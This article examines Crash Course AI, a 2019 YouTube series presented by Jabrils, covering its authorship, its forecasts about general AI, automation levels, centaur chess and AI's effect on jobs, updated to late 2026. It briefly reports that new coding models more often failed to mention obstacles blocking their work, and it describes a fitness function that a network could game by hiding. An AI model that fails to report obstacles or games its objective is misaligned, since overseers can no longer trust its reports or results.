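# Jabrils and Crash Course AI on the future of AI, general intelligence and risk

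## Jabrils, the course, and whose views it states

Jabrils is the online name of Jabril Ashe, an independent game developer who teaches programming and makes YouTube videos about games, code and artificial intelligence. He presented Crash Course AI, a free 20-episode introduction to AI on the educational YouTube channel Crash Course. The series ran from 9 August to 27 December 2019, ending almost three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Most of it explains how AI systems work. The last episode discusses the future: whether machines will ever match people in every area, how automation will affect jobs, and which uses of AI should worry the public.

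Jabrils presented all of this, often in the first person, but three academics wrote it. So when he says in Crash Course's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence #20* (2019) that "AI doesn't work that well yet", it is not obvious whether the opinion is his or theirs. This makes it hard to tell what Jabrils himself thinks about the future of AI.

### From GameMaker to AI experiments

Jabrils started making games as a child, when he got a copy of GameMaker, a program that lets beginners build games. He later worked at a comedy club and a radio station. These details come from the notes to a podcast interview released on 5 April 2024 by freeCodeCamp (2024), a charity offering free programming lessons. By then he had made many games, had been working on an anime for years, and was building Ultrabouters, a turn-based fighting game.

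He also teaches programming. freeCodeCamp hosts his five-hour introduction, which covers Python and C#, and his own YouTube channel is mainly about game development. Amazon (2022) put his following at almost half a million people and praised his "ability to make complex technology accessible", though that page is publicity for a conference he attended, so the praise is weak evidence. Crash Course probably wanted him because he could code and was used to an audience. Neither freeCodeCamp nor Amazon mentions any research career in AI, and his knowledge of the field seems to come from building software.

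### How the course worked

The novelist John Green and his brother Hank launched Crash Course in January 2012, with John teaching world history and Hank teaching biology. In 2014 they announced a partnership with PBS Digital Studios, the online-video arm of the American public broadcaster, and began bringing in other presenters so several series could run at once. The channel reached ten million subscribers in November 2019, while the AI series was still coming out.

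Crash Course introduced the series by saying that AI could do amazing things but also had "great potential for peril", so the producers wanted both people who would write code and people who never would to understand it. Class Central, a catalogue of online courses, lists the aims: students should finish able to tell the main types of machine learning apart, build several small AI systems, check a dataset for some causes of bias, and reason about how advances in AI may affect their own lives, "for better or for worse". It also describes the curriculum as university-level, which is fair for the topics, though each episode lasts only about eleven minutes.

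AI4K12's *Crash Course Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in a collection of teaching resources, lists episode titles much like the topics in an undergraduate syllabus. The list starts with supervised learning, where a system learns from examples that people have labelled, and moves through neural networks, language, reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), older rule-based AI, robotics and game playing. Later episodes cover how humans and AI work together, YouTube's recommendations, web search and algorithmic bias.

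Five of the twenty episodes are labs, in which Jabrils works through code that viewers can run themselves. The labs produce programs that read handwriting, write like a YouTuber, beat a video game, recommend films and tell cats from dogs. In Crash Course's *Let’s make an AI that destroys video games (LAB)*, which is fairly representative of the labs' level, Jabrils first builds TrashBlaster, a game similar to the arcade game Asteroids but with ocean rubbish in place of the rocks, and then builds an AI to beat it. The AI is an evolutionary neural network. To make one, the programmer typically starts with a batch of networks with random settings, lets each one play, and scores its performance with a formula called a fitness function. The programmer then makes the next batch from the best scorers, with small random changes, and repeats the cycle until a network plays well.

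Jabrils' co-host is John Green Bot, a robot with the founder's name, which serves as pupil, test subject and butt of the jokes.

### Four terms

Crash Course's opening episode, *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2019), sets a fairly low bar for calling something AI. A machine qualifies if it can make sense of data, with or without learning from it, and use what it finds to adjust its behaviour in pursuit of particular goals. John Green Bot meets this definition in the episode. After training on a set of photos, some of Jabrils and some not, it correctly names him in a new selfie. It cannot name anyone else, find its way around or hold a conversation, and when Jabrils argues for donuts over bagels, it identifies him again.

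The robot is an example of *narrow AI*, which does one task or a small family of tasks, such as recognising faces or recommending videos. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, could do the full range of intellectual tasks that a human can. The first episode presents AGI as something that novelists and film-makers like to imagine, and the last episode returns to it. *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A system could be general without being superintelligent, as an ordinary office worker is.

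*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. The TrashBlaster lab shows on a small scale why this is difficult. Evolution pushes the networks toward whatever the programmer's fitness function rewards. If that function gave points for staying alive but none for shooting rubbish, the likely winner would be a network that hides in a corner. The function therefore has to be "carefully crafted", which is how Crash Course describes the one in the lab.

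The words "superintelligence" and "alignment" do not appear in the first or last episode, possibly because the course is for beginners. The early date does not explain their absence, since both words were already standard in 2019 among AI safety researchers, who study how to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm.

### Who wrote the script

Crash Course credits Lana Yarosh, Yonatan Bisk and Tim Weninger as the writers of the series. Yarosh is a computer scientist at the University of Minnesota who studies how people, especially children, use computers and interact through them. Bisk is a computer scientist who works on language and robotics. Weninger researches social media and AI, and he now chairs the programme of the Notre Dame-IBM technology-ethics lab, according to the University of Notre Dame's profile page, *Timothy Weninger*. The channel usually hires experts in the subject of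 a series, and here those experts seem to have been the writers.

Their interests seem to show in the syllabus, though this is a guess from episode titles and job descriptions. Yarosh belongs to GroupLens, a research group best known for its work on recommender systems, and the course gives two episodes to recommendations and another to cooperation between people and machines. The credit covers the whole series without separating the episodes, so nobody can attribute the forecasts in the last one to Yarosh, Bisk or Weninger individually.

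Crash Course credits presenters who also write, so Jabrils' absence from the AI course's list of writers indicates that other people wrote it. The astronomer Phil Plait, for example, wrote and presented the astronomy series, and Thomas Frank did both for the study skills series.

Jabrils probably did more than read the scripts aloud. Nicole Sweeney, a Crash Course producer, explained in a 2018 interview that she and the host of a series go over each script after editing to assess its content. If that was still the practice in 2019, Jabrils had a chance to object to anything he thought badly wrong before he filmed it under his own name, so it is reasonable to suppose that he found the scripts acceptable at the time. This is much weaker evidence that he believes AGI is far off, because a host can check a script for mistakes without agreeing with every forecast in it, and presenters accept many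 sentences they would have worded differently.

The use of "I" in the scripts doesn't show whose views they state either. In the opening episode, the speaker has a baby niece who likes strawberries and doesn't like play-doh. In the closing one, he complains that he still can't ask his phone to do much, then reports good progress with John Green Bot, which has learned to recognise pizza. The niece may well exist, while the robot's education is a running joke, but Jabrils delivers both as "I", and a viewer can't tell which of the "I" sentences started with him and which came from Minnesota or Notre Dame. "We" is even less specific, and can mean the production team, the class or humanity at large. Some of the boldest lines come from outsiders. The machine-learning professor Andrew Ng called AI "the new electricity", and the writers have Jabrils add at once that this is "a pretty bold claim".

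Crash Course's handling of another series suggests that the channel is responsible for what its videos say. In October 2016 it withdrew the first episodes of a series on human geography, which Miriam Nielsen presented. John Green told viewers that the videos had factual mistakes and "too strident a tone", and he blamed a rushed production with too few staff and too little money. He treated the errors as the company's, so it would be odd to hold Jabrils personally to the script of episode 20.

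Crash Course's later series on AI is also not evidence of Jabrils's views, whatever it implies about the channel's, because he neither hosted nor wrote it. *Futures of AI*, a five-part series released in November and December 2025, was hosted by Kousha Navidar and written by Maya Lannen. According to the episode descriptions reproduced on TheTVDB, a television database, one episode is about the alignment problem, another covers how close the worst case is, and a third deals with how to govern AI. In the preview, Crash Course assured viewers that it "will never tell you what to think".

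### What Jabrils has said in his own name

Outside the course, there are few quotes from Jabrils about AI, and most concern things he has built. In 2022 he went to re:MARS, an Amazon conference in Las Vegas, where the company had set up a studio for visiting podcasters and YouTubers. "I built a 'spot-the-AI video game,'" he told Amazon. Players had to tell real images from AI-generated ones. He tried it on several of the company's senior staff, including Ken Washington, a vice president of software engineering, and Jeff Barr, chief evangelist of its cloud-computing business.

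Jabrils' words describe only how the game works, so it could be taken as a warning about fake pictures or as a bit of fun with a new toy. Amazon also chose those words for a page promoting its own event, where a guest's misgivings about AI, if he had any, would be unlikely to appear.

The freeCodeCamp interview is later and presumably much longer, but its published notes are brief. They list four topics: how he got into game development, his jobs at the comedy club and the radio station, the anime, and his advice to people who want to make games for a living. AI appears in a link to his video about a generator he built with AI tools to produce fake episodes of *Shark Tank*, the American television show where entrepreneurs pitch to investors. Next to the link is a remark about the show: "The best episodes of Shark Tank are the bad ideas." The notes do not name the speaker, who is probably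 Jabrils.

Both projects make playful use of generative AI, which is software that produces new text, images or sound, so Jabrils was willing to experiment with such tools at least by 2024. The projects don't show what he expects these tools to do to artists and programmers, since he could enjoy using them and dislike their effect on his trade, or the reverse. He earns his income from code and has spent years on an anime, so he has more reason than most to hold an opinion.

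Neither freeCodeCamp's notes nor Amazon's page contains any statement by Jabrils about AGI, superintelligence or catastrophic risk (harm on the scale of mass death or a permanent loss of human control). He may have discussed all three in his own videos or posts, and his silence in two short promotional texts is no sign of indifference. Neither a joke about *Shark Tank* nor a guessing game about fake images shows whether he is optimistic or worried about AI. The forecasts he read out in December 2019, including the one that general intelligence is a long way off, are Crash Course's.

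## How far off is general intelligence?

Crash Course never gave a date for AGI. In the first episode Jabrils says AI is "not even close" to the general intelligence of an average person, and in the last he says nobody is sure AGI is possible. Both statements were fair in 2019. The course also gave a reason to expect slow progress, saying researchers would need good specialised systems before they could combine them into a general one. That reasoning now looks weak, because the first widely useful general systems came from training a single large model on a huge range of text.

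### Why the writers thought AGI was far away

Crash Course calls the general AI of fiction "not super realistic", and the AI it covers is much more limited. In Crash Course's *Supervised Learning #2* (2019), John Green Bot can only say "Hello humanoid friend!" Jabrils has to replace the robot's talking program before it can learn to sort donuts from bagels. Most AI in 2019 worked roughly this way, in that a new task usually needed a new system or at least a new round of training.

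Jabrils also counts an optimistic forecast among the "ridiculously wrong predictions" in the first episode. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, reportedly said that a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" was three to eight years away. (The line comes from *Life* magazine, which Minsky later said had misquoted him.) The writers attribute the error to early researchers badly underestimating how much data and computing power AI would need. An IBM computer of that era could do about 200,000 operations a second, while a supercomputer in 2019 could do more than 30 quadrillion.

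This explanation is in tension with the course's pessimism. If AI had stalled for lack of data and computing power, and both were now growing fast, Minsky's mistake was weak evidence about AI progress in the next decade.

The last episode of Crash Course AI traces the goal of general intelligence to Alan Turing's 1950 paper on the imitation game, in which an interrogator questions a hidden human and a hidden machine and tries to work out which is which. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, an addition and a chess problem, so a machine that specialised in one of these would soon be identified. Over the next seventy years, researchers split into subfields such as computer vision and planning. By 2019 some were taking "baby steps" to combine them, for example by teaching a robot to understand language or having a model of the stock market read the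 news. Crash Course's *Robotics #11* (2019) also presents combining subfields as progress, and calls robotics exciting because it "brings together every area of AI into one machine".

Crash Course AI's main argument is that if general intelligence is a collection of special skills, it must be a long way off, because most of those skills are missing. Jabrils says it is too early to get excited about combining everything into AGI when "we still don't know how to make specialized AIs for most problems".

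### How good the argument looked in 2019

Voice assistants were the most general AI that most people had used, and Crash Course's *Web Search #17* (2019) explains why they got stuck so easily. An assistant like Siri turned a question into an incomplete fact, then searched a store of known facts for the missing piece. This worked well for "Who wrote *The Bluest Eye*?", but most systems couldn't answer "How many trees are in Ohio?" because few people had ever asked.

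Attempts at generality also had a poor record. Crash Course's *Symbolic AI #10* (2019) describes the General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw began in 1959. They separated the method of reasoning from the subject matter, so that one program could in principle work on anything, but somebody had to translate the subject into symbols first. Jabrils tries this with John Green Bot, telling it that the car is old, the car is smelly and the toaster is a machine, and soon concludes that the robot will never learn about the world at this pace. The General Problem Solver solved puzzles but did little else. The programs that did succeed were narrow. Jabrils says in Crash Course's *AI Playing Games #12* (2019) that computers had mastered strategy games "one-by-one", but a program that beat the world's best Go player could not hold a conversation.

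Most experts also expected a long wait. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, by Katja Grace and colleagues (2018), reported a 2016 survey of 352 machine-learning researchers, whose combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans within 45 years. Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran a similar survey in autumn 2019, while the course was coming out, and the forecast was a 50% chance by 2060.

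These surveys are weaker support than they seem. When Grace's team asked about the full automation of every occupation, which is nearly the same thing, the estimate rose to roughly 120 years. People with a firm view would not change their estimate by 75 years because of the wording. The researchers surveyed also gave a 10% chance of the earlier milestone within nine years, by about 2025. The course's "not even close" leaves out this possibility. It could have told viewers that AGI was probably decades away but that experts saw a real chance of it coming much sooner.

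### What the course expected instead

The writers expected specialised AI to spread into more areas of life. Their main source was Yolanda Gil and Bart Selman, two AI professors who led *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (2019) for the Computing Research Association. In Crash Course's summary, Gil and Selman predicted that AI would cut healthcare costs, personalise education, speed up scientific discovery and help national defence. Jabrils explains the optimism by saying that more people than ever were learning to build AI and that data researchers once copied out in libraries was now digital. His example is a robot gardener that combines free weather data with readings from personal weather stations to decide when to water the plants.

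The roadmap runs to 2039, so it is too early to judge most of these predictions, but the one about science soon did well. In November 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, the kind of specialised AI the prediction was about, largely solved the fifty-year-old problem of predicting the shapes of proteins.

Gil and Selman were also arguing for public money, including for new national research centres, so their document is partly a list of things worth funding. One of their research priorities was "integrated intelligence", the study of how to combine separate abilities such as reasoning, language and vision in one system. The course's assumption about the route to AGI was therefore one that many senior researchers shared.

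### How general models arrived first

Crash Course's *Natural Language Processing #7* (2019) teaches the method that proved the assumption wrong. In language modelling, a neural network reads part of a sentence and guesses the next word. Nobody has to label the data, because the text contains the right answer. One example is a long sentence about finding a birthday present for Dianna, a friend who loves physics. The word for what the present should relate to is missing, and the network must fill the gap. To guess "physics", it has to keep track of who Dianna is and what she likes.

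Almost any kind of knowledge helps in a guessing game like this, provided the text is varied enough. Being able to add helps with predicting the end of a worked sum, and being able to translate helps with predicting the French half of a bilingual page. A large enough network, trained on enough pages, picks up some of each skill.

Crash Course's *Unsupervised Learning #6* (2019) quotes the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who called learning without labels "the ultimate answer" to AI's grand ambitions. But a week later, the series presented translation and question answering as different systems and warned that what a model learns for one task "might not work for others". Jabrils explains that a robot that had read only recipes might think roses are made of icing. This is true, and the remedy was to train models on much more than one kind of text.

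In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained on about eight million web pages. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), Alec Radford and colleagues got it to summarise articles by adding "TL;DR:" at the end, although nobody had trained it to summarise. The summaries were poor and its translations were worse, so it was easy to see GPT-2 as a toy. The page for Crash Course's *Make an AI sound like a YouTuber (LAB)* links to a GPT-2 demonstration as an extra for curious viewers. In May 2020, five months after the final episode, OpenAI published GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger and could often do a new task from a few examples in its prompt.

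Developers later trained such models to follow instructions and gave them tools such as web browsers. They also used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the same basic method John Green Bot uses to find its charger in Crash Course's *Reinforcement Learning #9* (2019). So developers did join some systems together, but mostly by attaching tools to a model that was already broad.

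Most specialised problems had no solution in 2019, as the writers said, but they were wrong to infer that those problems had to be solved before AGI could be built. A general model can attempt a task for which nobody has built a specialised system.

Language models have since passed Turing's test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025) had people chat for five minutes with a human and a machine at once. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when the researchers told it to play a particular kind of person, and much less often when they didn't. Few people took this as the arrival of AGI. To pass, a machine has to seem human, which can mean hiding what it does well. In Turing's own paper, for example, the imagined machine waits thirty seconds before answering an addition problem and gets it wrong.

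### Levels of automation for an AI assistant

Crash Course's last episode uses another measure of progress, borrowed from cars. In 2014 the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) published a standard that ranks vehicles by how much they can drive without human help. Jabrils describes levels 1, 3 and 5, and his account is close to the standard but has two errors. The scale has six levels because it starts at 0. His example of level 1, cruise control that holds a constant speed, belongs at level 0 because it doesn't respond to traffic. Cruise control that slows down for the car in front is level 1.

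He then puts the assistants of 2019 at level 1, because they could set alarms but people still had to check their work, and asks viewers what levels 2 to 5 would be. The course leaves the question open. A fairly direct translation from cars would be:

| Level | Car | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Controls either steering or speed; the driver does the rest | Does one small thing on request, such as setting an alarm |
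| 2 | Controls both, while the driver watches the road | Does several steps of a job, while a person checks each one |
| 3 | Drives itself in certain conditions, and calls the driver back when it can't cope | Does a whole job of a familiar kind, and asks for help when stuck |
| 4 | Drives itself in certain conditions, and gets itself to safety if something fails | Runs one area of work, and repairs its own mistakes |
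| 5 | Drives anywhere a person could | Does anything a good human assistant could do at a computer |

The best coding agents of 2026 are around level 3. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, July 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude, supervised by one engineer, moved about 535,000 lines of code into another programming language in 11 days. The agents' weak point is asking for help. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports two tests in which the new models failed more often than the previous one to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding agent substantially reduced the problem. Still, a level 3 car that failed to report a broken sensor would be more dangerous than a level 2 car, because the driver would have stopped watching.

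The scale is also limited because levels 1 to 4 measure how independent a system is, and only level 5 requires it to be broad. The course doesn't mention this. A thermostat does one narrow job unattended for years, while the first version of ChatGPT could discuss almost anything but needed constant checking. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, deals with this by scoring performance, generality and autonomy separately. It places ChatGPT at "emerging", the lowest level of general AI.

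### How close AGI looks in late 2026

AI's independence is now growing quickly too. The evaluation group METR tracks AI "time horizons" in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026). A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. On a new and harder set of tasks, public models now reach up to 27 hours, and METR estimates that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase every year. If that continued, 27 hours would become nearly seven working weeks by November 2027.

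Succeeding half the time is a low standard for an assistant, and METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, where a computer can often check the answer. Performance on them may not carry over to work where success is hard to define, although METR finds that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

ARC-AGI-3 tests something closer to what the course meant by general intelligence. It puts an AI into small, unfamiliar game-like environments, where it has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, humans could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. By November, according to results that Zvi Mowshowitz collected in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. Astra reached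 100% on a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models, so a good part of the result depends on the software around the model. Even so, these models learn new games as they play, whereas the course described machines mastering games one at a time.

Forecasts have moved accordingly. When Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023, the date for even odds was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the previous year's survey. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* from the AI Futures Project (November 2026), a forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, goes much further. Everyone who wrote it thinks AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the forecaster among them with the shortest timeline gave only even odds of this before 2029. Their main evidence is an estimate of how much AI is already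 speeding up research at one lab, so an error in that estimate would affect the whole forecast.

LeCun, a prominent sceptic whom the course quoted with approval, has argued for years that larger language models would not reach human-level intelligence. He left Meta in late 2025 to build a different kind of AI. He thinks text contains too little about the physical world. A four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as the largest language models get from text, and has learned from it how objects move and what happens when they fall. LeCun's doubts about reasoning look weaker after the results of 2026, but those results don't test his point about the physical world, because METR's tasks and ARC-AGI-3 both take place inside a computer.

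How much this matters depends on what AGI has to do. The course says AI is nowhere near *Blade Runner* or *Her*, but the two films set different standards. Matching *Blade Runner* would take artificial people who can walk, fight and pass for human in person, while *Her* only requires a voice that can read email, organise a life and talk about anything. Leaving aside whether that voice has feelings, the assistants of 2026 are much closer to it. "Not even close" is no longer true for intellectual work, though LeCun's objection still applies to the robot butler that Jabrils wanted.

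The AI Futures Project also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That would be superintelligence, which the course doesn't forecast. The word does not come up in its lectures on language, games, robotics, reinforcement learning or bias. The games episode covers many machines that beat world champions, and Jabrils tells viewers not to underestimate them, but he never asks what would happen if one machine were that good at everything. Crash Course's *Humans and AI Working Together #14* (2019) comes closest, with a science-fiction AI that is built to minimise suffering and decides to end all life. The episode uses the story to argue that humans should check what AI does, but it doesn't discuss how they would check a system far more capable than themselves.

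## Will AI take people's jobs?

Crash Course answers yes, but its two episodes on the subject differ about what will happen to workers. In the episode on human-AI teams, Jabrils says there is "no question" that AI will take jobs, but argues that people who work alongside it will find new kinds of work. In the last episode, he warns that automation can "replace humans entirely" and says nobody can know whether America's drivers will lose their jobs.

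Studies since then have found signs that AI makes it harder for young people to start in some office jobs, but no large effect on overall employment. The hopeful half of the answer looks weaker, because its main example was chess, where people can now add very little to a computer's play.

### How people and AI would share the work

Crash Course would give AI the parts of a job that need memory, rules and repetition, and give people the parts that need nuance, social understanding and intuition. AI can search a huge number of options without getting tired or hungry. People are better at understanding each other because they have lived in the world.

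Jabrils gives four uses for a *human-AI team*, in which a person and an AI system share a task. In medicine, AI would search symptoms and published data for the most likely diagnoses, and the doctor would choose among them. In design, AI would apply limits such as weight and strength, and engineers would pick the practical options. In customer support, AI would answer easy questions about orders and returns, so staff would have time for the rest. Robots guided by people, such as a builder's exosuit or a search-and-rescue machine, would add strength and precision while people made the important decisions.

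AI would also need people to label its data, check its results for bias, and explain to customers why an algorithm recommended refusing them a loan. These tasks are the episode's best indication of what the new jobs might be.

In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant to suggest replies. The agents resolved about 14% more problems an hour. Novices improved by about a third, and the most experienced hardly at all. This is the kind of team Jabrils described, but it doesn't protect jobs by itself. If customers have the same number of problems, a company whose agents work 14% faster needs about 12% fewer agents. Jobs survive only if people want a lot more of the service once it gets cheaper or better.

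### Centaur chess

The episode's main example is centaur chess, in which a person plays with a computer's help. The computer looks several moves ahead and suggests promising moves, and the person chooses among them using experience, intuition and knowledge of the opponent. Jabrils says a team called Intagrand, led by Anson Williams, won the first centaur tournament in 2007.

The date is wrong. Garry Kasparov played the first such match in June 1998, against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, and a series of online tournaments began in 2005. The mistake probably comes from an event in Benidorm in December 2007, which the organisers billed as the "First Advanced Chess Tournament". Hernandez (2007) explained in *Chess Festival in Benidorm* that it was the first full tournament of its kind played face to face, after seven online. Thirty-one players brought their own computers to the hall. Williams,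 who had no chess rating and was seeded last, won with 6.5 points out of 8.

Jabrils then says that in 2014 AI alone won 42 games and centaur teams won 53. These appear to be points, with the halves dropped. Nickel (2014), in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, reported on an online tournament he was directing, in which 30 entrants could play as centaurs or leave everything to a chess program, known as an engine. After 18 of the 29 rounds, centaurs led engines by 53.5 points to 42.5. A win earns one point and a draw half a point, and most of the 96 games were draws:

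| | Centaur wins | Draws | Engine wins | Centaurs' share of points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur plays White | 20 | 30 | 4 | 65% |
| Centaur plays Black | 4 | 29 | 9 | 44% |
| All games | 24 | 59 | 13 | 56% |

The centaurs won 65% of the decisive games (24 of 37), which is better than the course's figures suggest but still weak evidence that they were the stronger side. They happened to play White more often, and White has the advantage of moving first. If each side had played White equally often, the centaurs' share of the points would have been about 54%. Two equally strong sides would also produce a split at least as uneven as 24 to 13 about one time in ten.

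The centaurs could also use several computers and engines at once, which may explain some of their lead. One private engine, running on powerful hardware, played 30 of the games and finished level, with four wins, four losses and 22 draws. Intagrand did win the tournament, with 20.5 points from 29 games according to The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014), a point ahead of the runner-up.

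The people also seem to have helped at a different stage of the game from the one Jabrils describes. He has the computer handle the early game, which he calls "relatively mindless", and brings the human in later. Nickel thought the centaurs' advantage came mainly from exploiting a good opening, and almost vanished without one. He also credited people with choosing better plans for later in the game, but those plans often began in the opening.

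Chess engines in 2014 still misjudged some positions. In one game Erdogan Günes, playing as a centaur, had a winning queen check, but several engines scored it as no better than a draw, so he trusted them and played something else. In a later test, an engine called Houdini took 80 minutes to rate the check as at all promising, while another, Stockfish, found the winning line in about three. A person could therefore make a real difference by comparing engines or knowing when to give one more time, but not by simply accepting an engine's score.

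### Can a person still help a chess engine?

Jabrils's claim in November 2019 that Intagrand was considered the best chess player in the world, "among humans and AI", was already out of date. An engine had won a big freestyle tournament in 2017, and the best centaur, a team of humans and AI, had come third. In *Gwern about centaurs*, avturchin (2018) relayed the essayist Gwern Branwen's prediction that humans would soon be "only a liability" in such teams. One reader objected that chess is too simple to be a guide to the rest of human work. Gwern replied that in that case Kasparov and the economist Tyler Cowen shouldn't have generalised from it either. His reply also applies to Crash Course, which concludes from chess that teams "could be promising in other parts of our lives too".

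Correspondence chess is the best place to look for a surviving human contribution, because players may use any engine and think for days about a move. Jon Edwards won the 32nd world championship, which ended in 2022, with two wins and 14 draws. One win came from an opponent's clerical error and the other from a player who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. Setting those two players' mishaps aside, The Spectator Australia's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) counted one ordinary decisive result in the other 120 games. In the next final, the first 55 finished games were all draws, according to Uski's *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* (2023). One of the players then died, which added nine wins at once.

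Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, describes how he used to win by finding good moves beyond the range of the engines. In the final, he instead manoeuvred for 37 moves to make his opponent advance one pawn by one square, as part of a plan too long for an engine to calculate. The next step would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which is a draw under the rules. Edwards thinks slow plans like this may be the main hope people have left.

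All these draws show that hardly anyone adds enough to beat another player with the same tools. They don't prove that people add nothing, since both sides had a person and an engine. In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh (2024) simulated a team of Leela, a superhuman engine, and Maia, a program that imitates human players, and found that in principle the two could do much better together than either alone. But such a team has to know when the weaker player's move is better, and a person who could reliably tell would already be very close to the engine's strength.

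### Do teams do better in other work?

A team of a person and an AI may do better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, in which case the employer has no reason to keep the person. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, therefore argues that a test of real synergy has to measure the person, the AI and the team separately, and that the team has to beat both the person and the AI.

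*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analyzed 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people and AI working together did significantly worse than whichever was better alone. Combining them tended to help when the person was better than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. A likely reason is that people who know a task well can tell when to ignore bad advice, while people who know it less well than the AI often overrule good advice.

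Results also depended on the type of task. Teams of people and AI often did worse on decisions, the first of Jabrils' four uses, but showed more promise on creative work, which includes his second use, design. However, only about a tenth of the results were for creative tasks. Most of the experiments also used older AI than anything on sale in 2026. Newer AI is more capable, but that could hurt teams as easily as help them, since they did worst where the AI already outperformed the person.

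Diagnosis may be an exception. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for about 2,100 realistic written cases. Mixed groups of doctors and AI models were more accurate than doctors alone or AI alone, because the two made different kinds of mistakes, which cancelled out. But the researchers used a formula to combine the answers, whereas in the episode the doctor picks from a list the AI has already narrowed down, so a diagnosis the AI missed may never come up. The study supports using both doctors and AI, though not necessarily in the way Jabrils suggests.

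### Spreadsheets and accountants

Crash Course's other reason for hope is the history of the spreadsheet. Jabrils says spreadsheets put many bookkeepers out of work but created accounting jobs, in which computers did the sums and people dealt with clients and harder questions.

The American radio programme *Planet Money* reported in *Spreadsheets!* (2015) that the United States had about 400,000 fewer bookkeeping and accounting clerks than in 1980, but about 600,000 more accountants. Once spreadsheets let companies recalculate a whole budget in seconds, managers asked for many more budgets. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of accountants to grow by about 5% between 2024 and 2034, and the number of bookkeeping clerks to shrink by about 6%.

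The spreadsheet wasn't the only cause of the gains, because the whole American workforce grew by about half over those 35 years and tax and company law became more complicated. The gains also went largely to different people. Unlike bookkeepers, accountants usually need a degree, so a clerk who lost her job in 1985 was unlikely to get one of the new jobs.

A spreadsheet could add up the accounts but couldn't explain them to a client, which left much of the job to people. AI can now attempt both. The analogy works only as long as the new jobs include something that AI does badly or that customers want a person to do.

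### Drivers and factory workers

In the final episode, Crash Course asks what self-driving vehicles would do to truck, delivery and tractor drivers, who together held some of the most common jobs in the US in 2014. Driverless vehicles have since arrived, but they have replaced few of these drivers. Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in spring 2025. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck maker's request, though the software still drove. The United States has more than two million heavy-truck drivers, and many also load freight, carry out inspections and do paperwork.

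Taxi drivers have more immediate reason to worry. In February 2026, Waymo, Google's sister company, reported more than 400,000 paid rides a week across six American metropolitan areas. Remote staff can advise its cars in difficult situations. This is a kind of human-AI team, but one adviser can serve many cars, while a conventional taxi needs its own driver.

On factory work, Jabrils relies on the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, who said that American manufacturing output was rising while manufacturing jobs were disappearing. The number of jobs did fall over the long run, from about 19.5 million in 1979 to fewer than 13 million in 2019. But factories added more than a million jobs during the 2010s, so the decline had paused when the episode came out.

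Automation was also only one of the causes. Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and colleagues estimated in 2016 that competition from Chinese imports cost the US at least two million jobs between 1999 and 2011, in factories and elsewhere. Susan Houseman, in *Understanding the Decline of U.S. Manufacturing Employment* (2018), showed that much of the growth in output came from the computer industry, where statisticians count a faster chip as more output. Other factories had not become nearly as productive as the total suggested. Vardi still had a point about robots, since Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found in *Robots and Jobs* (2020) that employment and wages fell in parts of the US where industry installed more robots.

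### What has happened since ChatGPT

The clearest sign of harm from newer AI is among young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from ADP, America's largest payroll company, to compare jobs by how much of the work AI could do. Among people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as programming and customer service, employment fell by 13% relative to less exposed jobs after late 2022. Employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses were mainly in jobs where people used AI to replace work rather than to help with it.

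AI may not be the only cause, because interest rates rose in 2022 and technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. The researchers tried to account for these factors by comparing workers within the same company, and the gap remained.

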